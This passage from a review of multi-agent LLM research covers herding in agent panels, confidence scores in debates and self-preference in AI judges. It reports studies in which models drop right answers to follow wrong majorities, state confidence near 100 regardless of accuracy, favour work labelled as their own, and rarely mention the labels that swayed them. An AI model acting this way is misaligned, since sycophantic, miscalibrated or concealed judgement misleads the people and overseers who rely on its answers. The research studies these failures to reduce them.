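Here pᵢ is the share of song i in a group that saw counts, and qᵢ is its share among agents that chose alone. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human value with counts alone and four times with sorted lists.

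With sorted lists, early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than their independent appeal did. Human groups partly recovered from these effects. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. For the models with sorted lists, the average change in this match was close to zero.

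More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, a model's D correlated at −0.85 with its score on an index of general ability. GPT-5 came close to the human value, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, diverged more than eight times as far. When lists were sorted, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also varied slightly less between parallel groups than people did. The finding that models herd more than people therefore applies mainly to weaker models and those that do not reason before answering.

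Even that comparison is loose, as the researchers acknowledge. People listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while agents had to pick exactly four from a list of titles. It's hard to judge a song by its title, so a popularity count is a useful clue. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, they herded less. Choosing songs has no right answer, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a deliberating panel would lose.

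### Reading the reports before a private vote

Private voting doesn't prevent herding if the agents have already read one another's views. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) studied teams of agents that try to identify which part of their own system caused a failure. One team was TradingAgents, in which twelve agents with roles such as market analyst and risk manager make investment decisions. The researchers planted one fault in each session. Every agent then assessed its own behaviour and that of the others, and voted privately on who was to blame.

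In one condition, agents voted straight after writing their own assessments. In another, they first read a summary of all the assessments, which ended with a list of components that more than one agent had flagged. The table shows the results for TradingAgents.

| Model | Accuracy, own assessment only | Accuracy after reading all | Unanimous votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.3% | 36.3% | 0% → 55% |
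| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.3% | 34.3% | 0% → 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.7% | 53.9% | 4% → 30% |

The researchers ran the same comparison on a medical rehabilitation team and on a set of failures from other multi-agent systems. Unanimity rose for every model on every test. Changes in accuracy on these two tests ranged from −5.3 to +2.5 points, which is within the range expected by chance, so the large losses are specific to the trading team.

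Much of the damage came from an oddity in the trading data: one feed reported financial results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but most agents mentioned it in their assessments. Agents that repeatedly read about it added the analyst who used the feed to their lists of suspects. Most still named the real culprit too, but the innocent analyst now got as many votes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the agents had switched from looking for the cause of the failure to looking for anything unusual.

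The ballot probably made this worse, because agents could accuse several components at once. With a single vote each, some would have had to choose between the culprit and the distraction. The summary also showed which agent had written each assessment, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of showing the counts from the effect of showing who wrote what.

Sharing assessments can make individual agents more accurate without helping the group much. On the mixed set of failures, GPT-OSS 120B votes were exactly right 20% of the time before agents read all the assessments and 36% afterward. But the group's accuracy rose by less than two points, because unanimous votes became three times as common and the agents now made the same mistakes.

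In another condition, agents questioned one another before voting. This removed much of the unanimity, but the groups did no better, beyond chance differences, than those that voted right after their own assessments. The best design for this task was to have each agent think separately and let the program combine the votes.

### Agents also change their minds alone

An agent that changes its answer after seeing a majority might have changed it anyway. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 questions, read one-line messages from six scripted peers and answer again. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure, and 33.9% when three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer more often with six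 unsure peers (44.0%) than with the divided ones (39.5%).

Messages from six unsure peers suggest that the question is hard, so they are not a neutral baseline. Batra and colleagues used a better control called reflection, in which agents reconsider alone for as many rounds as the debate lasts.

Each group consisted of three copies of the same model. Compared with reflection, three rounds of debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. Debate increased agreement much more than accuracy. It was only about one point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, and for Llama even that gain could have been due to chance.

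Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters a group of three was worth:

Effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly. The group is worth three voters if the agents succeed and fail independently (ρ = 0), and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions the agents initially disagreed about, each group was worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

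Most of this agreement formed around an existing majority. When a group began with a two-to-one split and fully agreed three rounds later, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

Arguments still mattered in these debates. Qwen's log-odds moved 0.59 towards a disagreeing peer's answer when Batra and colleagues showed it only its peers' final answers, and 1.31 when they showed it only the reasoning. A designer who hides counts to reduce herding should therefore try to keep the arguments visible, since hiding whole responses also removes reasoning the agents could learn from.

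### When is following the majority right?

In the cascade model, the third agent is right to follow the first two, because their votes reflect separate evidence. But a tally doesn't show whether some agents copied others or how accurate the agents usually are, so an agent that sees only the tally can't tell how much weight to give the majority.

Qu and colleagues report that models follow wrong majorities more readily than right ones. They measured harmful revision, a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and beneficial revision, a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

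| What the six peers said | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three right, three different wrong answers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |
| All gave the right answer | – | 51.5% |

Peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised harmful revision by 47.3 points compared with the divided group, while peers who unanimously gave the right answer raised beneficial revision by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

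The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. In the divided group, the right answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one. That helps models keep a right answer or correct a wrong one, so unanimous right peers have less to add. Comparing the two unanimous groups gives a gap of 11.4 points. Part of this gap probably reflects difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge, because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. The peers also gave no reasons, so a model that couldn't solve the question had no explanation to learn from.

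Wrong majorities also did harm that is not counted in these figures. Among models that were already wrong, 56.8% switched to the wrong answer that all six peers gave. In a real panel, such switches would concentrate scattered errors, which correct votes can often outnumber, on one wrong answer.

### What a history of right or wrong answers does

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, found that most models were easier to correct than to mislead. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions and tests each model under five protocols. In the first, the model answers alone. In the second, it answers after six scripted peers all give the right answer, and in the third, after they all give the same wrong answer.

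The last two protocols, "trust" and "doubt", add five rounds of discussion before the final question. Under "trust", the peers are right in those rounds and wrong on the final question. "Doubt" is the reverse. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct. The table shows four of the 11 models tested.

| Model | Wrong answers fixed by right peers | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Right answers lost under trust | Right answers lost under doubt |
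| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Qwen2 7B followed nearly any unanimous group. The three larger models corrected a wrong answer two to three times as often as they replaced a right one with a wrong one. BenchForm compares separate answers to the same question, with and without peers, so some changes would have happened by chance, but chance seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

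Under doubt, agents dropped right answers they would have given alone after a group with a poor history gave the same answers. Weng and colleagues count these losses as conformity, but the agents were rejecting the group's answer. Llama 3 70B did this with 69.9% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. So models use their peers' records even without names or scores, but some overreact. Pseudonyms that last over several questions carry this risk, because an agent can learn to reject whatever a certain peer says.

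The number of peers that agreed also affected these results. When only three of the six peers gave the right answer under doubt, Llama 3 70B lost 32.6% of its right answers instead of 69.9%. A single dissenter did not always help, and for Qwen2 72B it raised one of these loss rates from 30.0% to 39.9%.

### Prompts that make agents stubborn

Both studies tried to make models more independent through prompts. Weng and colleagues gave models a persona that encouraged independent thinking. They measured independence as the share of questions a model answered correctly without peers that it still answered correctly in both the trust and doubt conditions. With the persona, this share rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised Llama's share to 68.5%, but it made Qwen2 72B lose 45.0% of its correct answers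 in the trust condition, up from 30.5%.

A higher score is not always an improvement, because it doesn't measure whether the model still accepts help. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers after reading their peers' responses, harmful revision under a unanimous wrong group fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but beneficial revision under a unanimous right group also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision further, to 36.5%, and also reduced beneficial revision. The prompts mostly made models keep their first answers and did little to help them judge which peers were right.

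### Breaking a wrong consensus

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles to test whether agents can correct a shared mistake. Each puzzle has several characters who make statements about one another. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and a spy can do either. Agents first assign a role to every character, then discuss the characters one at a time and may revise each assignment.

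Agents that began a discussion in a majority with the right answer kept it more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a majority with a wrong answer usually did not correct it. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Resisting a wrong majority seems to depend heavily on being able to solve the puzzle.

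Moving from a wrong majority to the right answer had the strongest positive link with a group's final accuracy of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked. This is partly arithmetic, since correcting a wrong answer raises the score and keeping a right one doesn't, but it still shows that groups have the most to gain from overturning wrong majorities. Other things being equal, groups that began without a clear majority on some characters also finished more accurate, which fits the idea that early disagreement keeps more answers under consideration.

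Debate worked much better here than in most of the other experiments. The share of puzzles that groups solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Agents can check arguments about a logic puzzle step by step, which may explain part of the success. But Wu and colleagues ran no reflection control, so some of the gain may come from going through the puzzle again, one character at a time. A supervisor model such as GPT-5 also settled characters that the agents could not agree on.

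### A secret ballot for the reader

Anonymity can hide an agent's own vote from its peers, though designers usually think of it as hiding the peers' identities from the agent. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding the agent's vote matters. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 choosing between an apple and a banana to display in a room. They gave it a private preference for one fruit and the opinions of a few colleagues who all preferred the other.

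The models were voting between two fruits, and neither was the right answer, so their colleagues' opinions contained little evidence. Yet four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the prompt said that everyone would see their names and votes than when the ballot was anonymous. GPT-5.1 did not react to a named ballot alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect later performance evaluations. Telling models that they would keep working with the same colleagues had a similar effect on four of the six.

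Bito et al. interpret this as normative influence, the wish to fit in. For comparison, they told the models that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. This also raised conformity in five of the six models, so both kinds of cue can influence the same model.

The result is weaker evidence about questions with right answers, because the prompt had assigned the preference and a model loses nothing by giving up an apple. The sentence about a named ballot may also have acted as a hint to go along with the others. Even so, an easy remedy is to collect votes privately and not mention in the prompt that peers will see or evaluate them.

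### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

A group can also herd when no answer has an early lead, if all its members share a slight bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Each atom in a magnet tends to align with its neighbours, but heat disrupts this. Below a critical temperature, the heat is too weak to prevent alignment, and a slight push in one direction makes nearly all the atoms line up. Physicists call this sudden change a phase transition.

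For agents that choose between A and B, let m be the balance of votes, from −1 if everyone chooses B to +1 if everyone chooses A. Leaving out random variation, the balance in the next round is:

m(next) = tanh[(λ × z × m + h) / T]

Here z is the number of peers each agent sees, λ is how strongly it follows each of them, and h is its own leaning. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

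The critical point is where λz/T equals 1. If agents would choose A 52.5% of the time on their own, h/T is 0.05. With λz/T at 0.5, the group then settles at about 55% for A. At 1.5, the majority grows each round until about 94% choose A. Small groups show a gradual rise instead of a sharp jump, because a few random votes can change the balance.

Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or choosing Jane or John for a job. At low temperatures, weak leanings grew into near-total agreement within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that built share portfolios together converged on US companies.

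When T is close to zero, every copy of a model gives its most probable answer even if it never sees a peer, so agreement at a low temperature is not enough to show herding. The growth in agreement from one round to the next is better evidence. The estimates of λ are also puzzling, because they were negative for the GPT models, meaning that these agents tended to move away from the majority, yet GPT-4.1 Nano agents reached some of the strongest agreement in the paper.

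According to the equation, herding should weaken when each agent sees fewer peers, which lowers z. Okawa found weaker consensus when agents saw fewer of the others' answers. Raising the temperature should also help, though it makes each answer more random. But the leaning h can point towards the right answer or towards a bias, and conformity amplifies either one, so on questions that most agents would get right alone, it produces a correct consensus.

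Mixing models also reduced agreement. In groups of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek, the final balance of votes ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 as Okawa varied the bias. In groups that combined the models, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Models with different leanings and levels of conformity respond differently to the same majority, so the group's overall response is less steep. Some of this is averaging, since a mixed group usually falls between the extremes of its members.

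Weaker consensus is useful only if it preserves more right answers, which can be tested on the logic puzzles but not on choices without right answers. On the puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that mixed teams of strong models did modestly better than three copies of one strong model. Teams of only weak models gained almost nothing from changes such as a longer debate.

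## Should agents see one another's confidence?

A model's track record is the same for every question, but its confidence can vary. In the infant case, a model with a poor track record in medicine may know how gut infections affect lactase, while the strongest model on the panel is guessing. If each agent's confidence reflected this, the others could tell whom to follow without knowing any model's name. But the agents produce their own confidence figures, which may be wrong.

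### Getting a number from a model

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask it to end its answer with a score, for example from 0 to 100. A program can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) multiplies these probabilities and takes the nth root for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers don't look less certain just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give √0.72, or about 0.85. Since the agent writes its reasoning first, this figure may partly measure how well the answer fits that reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

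A third method asks the same question repeatedly and counts how often the answer recurs, so if the model answers B in seven of ten tries, its confidence in B is 70%. This takes more computation but separates right from wrong answers better. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On hard questions, the confidence that models stated reached 64% on this measure for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while agreement over repeated samples reached about 85% for both.

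The designer can show each agent's confidence to its peers, use it to decide whose message they read first, or give it only to the aggregator. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists other uses, such as admitting only some arguments to the debate or sending each question to the cheapest agent that is confident enough.

### One overconfident agent

Suppose two agents correctly choose B and each state 70% confidence, while a third chooses A and states 99%. If the aggregator believes these figures and applies the log-odds weights described earlier, the totals are:

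B: 2 × ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 2 × 0.85 ≈ 1.69

A: ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.60

The wrong answer wins, with apparent odds of about 18 to 1, although a simple majority would have chosen B. The third agent's answer would have won with any confidence score above about 84.5%. If the agent's "99%" answers are right only 60% of the time, its vote should have a weight of only 0.41, and B wins easily.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An agent that states 75% on every question and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its peers can't use those scores to decide which of its answers to doubt.

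### Better debates with visible scores

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. The two agents answered separately and then took turns over two rounds, reading each other's reasons, answers and confidence. The tests covered general knowledge, mixed reasoning and two kinds of maths.

They also corrected the scores using questions with known answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a raw score s into the probability that the answer is correct, 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)), where A and B are fitted constants. Histogram binning groups the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities, so it works only with token probabilities. This table averages the published accuracies over both pairs and all four tests.

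| Correction | Stated scores | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Histogram binning | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| Temperature scaling | – | 75.7% |
| Platt scaling | 76.3% | 76.0% |

Without any confidence scores, the average was 72.7%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the versions also chose the final answer differently. If the agents still disagreed at the end, the version without scores picked one of their answers at random, while the others took the more confident agent's answer. An aggregator could choose the more confident agent's answer without showing either agent a score.

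But the random choice can't explain why individual agents improved too. With Platt scaling, every agent finished more accurate on every test than in the debate without scores, by about three points on average.

The scores themselves may not explain all of it either. With uncorrected stated scores, the wrong agent was more often the confident one at the start in four of the eight combinations of pair and test, yet accuracy in those four was still 2.2 to 4.6 points higher than without scores. The prompt also told agents to pay special attention to the scores and to evaluate an answer further if its score was low, which may have made them more careful whatever the scores were. Lin and Hooi could have tested this by giving agents random scores.

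Correcting confidence scores matters most when the models differ. Platt scaling can change which of two different models is more confident, but it normally preserves the order of a single model's scores, so it wouldn't change which of several identical copies is the most confident. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 still disagreed on some answers after their first exchange. In these disagreements, the agent with the right answer had the higher raw token probability in only 27 of the 99 cases where the two probabilities differed. With Platt scaling, it had the higher score in 100 of the 174 cases where the scores differed.

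### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues trained the agents instead of correcting their scores afterwards. Five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B debated over five rounds and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 10. The training reward for a confidence w, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was proportional to:

ln(w) if the answer is right, ln(1 − w) if it is wrong

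This gives agents the highest average reward for stating their true confidence. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%. A second stage of training also rewarded agents for answering correctly after reading their peers' answers and confidence scores, so that they would learn to use the scores as well as state them.

On hard questions, the first stage cut the calibration error from 26 to 17 percentage points for Llama and from 22 to 15 for Qwen. A right answer now had higher confidence than a wrong one about 75% of the time, which is still worse than repeated sampling.

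After both stages, debate beat a majority vote among untrained agents in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Some of this gain came from practice at choosing among answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained other agents to choose without the confidence reward. When both kinds of agent started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence training added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

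They also write that confidence training won on every dataset even without the varied start. But in their figures, it lost 5 of those 16 comparisons, though the rival agents did have the varied start.

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, though it is less clear that agents learned to weigh one another's confidence scores. During training, they stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and gave only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical". An agent can use those words without considering anyone's confidence. Hiding or shuffling the scores after training would show how much the agents relied on them.

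### When nearly every score is 100

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used confidence in all three ways at once. Each of ten copies of a model saw its peers' answers, scores and shortened reasoning, with the most confident peer first, and summed confidence broke ties in the final vote. The scores before any discussion contained very little information:

| Model | Scores at the maximum of 100 | Mean when right | Mean when wrong | Correlation with being right |
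| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.8% | 99.1 | 97.6 | 0.083 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.6% | 99.6 | 95.0 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 90.5 | 88.9 | 0.024 |

In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents stated the same confidence, so the order of messages was effectively arbitrary. After debate on hard arithmetic problems, Ministral agents had an average confidence of 98.1 and an average accuracy of 14.4%.

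Debate also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong agents, compared with agents that reconsidered alone. For Qwen on hard exam questions, the gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.4. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's control, where agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, it fell to 0.7, and the other models showed similar drops. This casts doubt on their explanation that sycophancy narrows the gap, since reading a lot of extra text may be enough to do so.

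Teams that debated were also less accurate than teams that reconsidered alone, in all six combinations of model and test. Every debating team could see the confidence scores, so we can't tell whether seeing them lowered accuracy. The study does show that the scores were nearly worthless, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

A newer model did little better. In Ji's panel of GPT-5.5 Chat agents, second-round confidence correlated at 0.10 with being right and at 0.69 with the same agent's first-round confidence. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 0.9 or above only about 58%. Half the claims in each dataset had supporting evidence, so a coin toss would score 50%. Platt scaling can't correct this, because it fits a curve that only rises or only falls, which can't make the middle scores the most reliable.

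Debate slightly improved the confidence scores here. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, whereas it fell for the small models.

Confidence scores can also rise just because an argument goes on. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked opposing debaters for their chances of winning. In debates between different models, the average rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the close, although two opponents' chances can't total more than 100%. When debaters were told in the prompt that their chance was 50%, their estimates still rose to 57.1%.

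### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues' version of the fair-game model, in which average belief can drift towards the truth, explains much of the disagreement. Each answer adds belief in proportion to its confidence, so the drift depends on the share of all stated confidence that belongs to right answers:

Share = p × c_right / [p × c_right + (1 − p) × c_wrong]

Here p is the agents' accuracy, and c_right and c_wrong are their average confidence when right and wrong. If agents are right half the time and their confidence matches the Qwen averages in the table, the share is 99.1 / (99.1 + 97.6), or 50.4%. Even an agent that relied entirely on its peers' weighted answers would gain only 0.4 percentage points in a round. If confidence averaged 80 for right answers and 40 for wrong ones, the share would be 67%.

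Showing agents one another's confidence helps only if the scores differ between right and wrong answers and the agents respond to that difference. Otherwise, it gives more influence to whichever agent sounds most confident.

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test. In their logic-puzzle debates, they varied only whether agents could see one another's uncorrected confidence scores, which ranged from 1 to 10. Showing the scores raised accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (standard error 1.7), which is compatible with no effect but also with a gain as large as the one Lin and Hooi found. Agreement between agents did not change significantly either.

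### Confidence in the wording

Removing the confidence score still leaves phrases such as "this is clearly" and "I suspect" in the answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two reasoning models debate questions about cause and effect, found that more confident arguments persuaded the models more often. The results do not show whether the models responded to the score or to better arguments. However, in 577 cases, debate corrected a first speaker that had given a wrong answer with over 90% confidence.

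*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tests the effect of confident wording when debaters give no confidence scores. One agent explains the true answer in a neutral tone, another defends a false one forcefully and without expressing doubt, and a judge chooses which answer is correct. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an eloquent but wrong agent can sometimes sway others. The forceful tone is always paired with the false answer, so the design can't measure how much that tone would help the true one.

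Ji found almost no correlation between hedging and either accuracy (−0.03) or stated confidence (−0.01) in 3,000 pieces of reasoning, so tone may not help agents judge whether a peer is right. Wording is also hard to remove without losing the peer's reasoning, which Batra and colleagues found influences an agent more than the peer's final answer does. A program could rewrite every message in the same neutral tone, but it would have to keep specific doubts, such as "this assumes the infection has cleared", so that the reader knows what to check.

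### Giving confidence only to the aggregator

A designer can let agents exchange reasoning but give their confidence scores only to the program that combines their answers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tests this on 30 pairings of small open-weight models. Each agent answers, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The program corrects all the confidence scores, then keeps an agent's first answer unless its confidence has risen by more than a fitted threshold, in which case it uses the second. If the two resulting answers agree, the program adds their log-odds, and if they differ, it chooses the one with the higher confidence score.

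Adding agents' log-odds counts any evidence they share twice. If two independent agents each have 80% confidence in the same answer, a combined confidence of 94% is justified, but agents that have read each other's reasoning are not independent. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the summed log-odds by a discount fitted on separate questions. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the 94% to about 86%. The discount doesn't change the chosen answer, but it makes the final confidence more accurate, which helps a person decide which answers to check.

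The next table, which uses stated confidence, shows the change in F1 (a score similar to accuracy) compared with the better single agent. The middle column gives results for Elahi and colleagues' own version of Lin and Hooi's method.

| Test | Plain debate | Lin and Hooi's method | Confidence used by the aggregator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no questions | −4.8 | −5.3 | +0.5 |
| Stance detection (VAST) | −6.0 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
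| Stance detection (EZStance) | −8.2 | −7.3 | −0.9 |
| Hate speech detection | −3.3 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| College-level MMLU | +4.4 | +4.4 | +3.4 |

Lin and Hooi's method did about as well as plain debate here, which weakens the evidence for the gains they reported. The baseline may explain part of the difference in results, because plain debate in this study used the answer of the agent that had done better on separate questions, rather than choosing at random. The models and most of the tasks also differed.

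The aggregator avoided nearly all the losses from debate, partly because it kept the scores private. It could also return to the agents' first answers, which neither of the other methods could do. A fair test would keep this aggregator and change only whether the agents see the scores.

Until someone runs that test, keeping the scores private is the safer choice. An aggregator can ignore scores that are all 100, but an agent that has read them may already have changed its answer. The aggregator needs to know which model gave each score, because a 90 from Phi-4 and a 90 from GPT-4o-mini can mean different things. To correct for that difference, it also needs questions with known answers that resemble the real ones, since Lin and Hooi warn that a correction fitted on one set of questions may fail on another.

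## Do judges favour their own work, and does removing names stop it?

A judge on a panel may have to grade its own answer. Even with the names removed, it may recognize its own writing, or prefer that answer because it reflects the judge's taste.

### Two labels, ten judges

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels on a task where judges had no writing style to recognize. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 elements it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another, and whether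 the story seems worth telling.

No model wrote a story, so no judge could spot its own phrasing. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple program, which compared each selection with the others, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

To test the effect of labels, the researchers paired one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes labelled as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores on all four qualities by an average of 0.43 points, ranging from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for how much the elements depend on one another.

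Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Selections labelled "own" averaged 4.92 if the judge had made them and 4.91 if it hadn't. This similarity was nearly guaranteed, because the judge had already given the two selections in each pair similar scores. The pairing doesn't explain the effect of the label itself, because each selection appeared under both labels.

The table shows six of the ten judges. The last two columns give the change from the judge's scores without labels.

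| Judge | Own work minus others' work, no labels | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own" than under "another language model". On average, the first label raised scores by 0.15 points and the second lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from marking others down. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models discounted an out-group more than they favoured an in-group. But judges can also infer from "another language model" that no person made the selection, so part of the drop may be a discount for machine work. Adding the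 label "a person's selection" would help separate that discount from bias against other models.

The effect was weaker for research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 of them, and a model that was not a judge rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. As a share of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for story selections. The drop in feasibility shows that the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. Perhaps a judge that sees a proposal as more novel also sees it as harder to carry out.

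### Real names bring reputations

Chae and colleagues named no models, so reputation could not affect their results. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles, then chose the best post for each title when the posts had no names, true names or false names attached.

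| Judge | Chose its own post, no names | Chose its own post, true names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% |

If the three judges agreed on which posts were best, the percentages in each column would add up to 100. Without names they add up to 142, so the judges favoured their own posts, or at least each wrote the kind of post it liked. With true names the total falls to 116, so names reduced self-preference overall, because Gemini gave its own posts a smaller share of its votes. With names shown, all three judges gave Claude's posts 54% to 60% of their votes.

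The runs with false names also suggest that a model's reputation affects how judges vote. In one run, Gemini's posts carried Claude's name and Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's. Claude still chose the posts it had written 54.2% of the time. In another run, where its posts carried Gemini's name and ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's, it chose the posts it had written only 18.5% of the time. Claude's votes in the first run don't fit Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges in that run favoured whatever they believed to be their own. The study used ten titles and no significance tests, so the exact figures are rough, and the models' reputations may have changed since mid-2025.

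Telling a model that it wrote a text can even make it agree with the text less. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, and varied the stated source. Three of the four agreed less when the prompt named them as the author, whether or not this was true. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when no source was given, but at 0% when told that it had written the statement, explaining that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. The label here seems to have led the model to give the position it was supposed to take. The study measured agreement rather than quality, so its result only partly conflicts with the one from Chae and colleagues.

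Vaguer labels also affect judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached source labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. The rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer changed by 18 percentage points when "Expert" and "Unknown" were swapped, and by 7 when "Human" and "Unknown" were swapped. Judges generally preferred experts to other people, people to language models, and language models to unknown sources. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same order and adds that judges hardly ever mentioned the label when explaining their choice. An overseer who reads only the explanations would therefore miss the effect.

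Some model judgements seem unaffected by labels. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, people gave the flawed comments 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when the label said a human had written them. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels. A judge can find a fallacy in the text itself, whereas story selections and blog posts have no right answer to check. The labels never named the judge as the author, so the study doesn't test self-preference.

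### Good work or favouritism?

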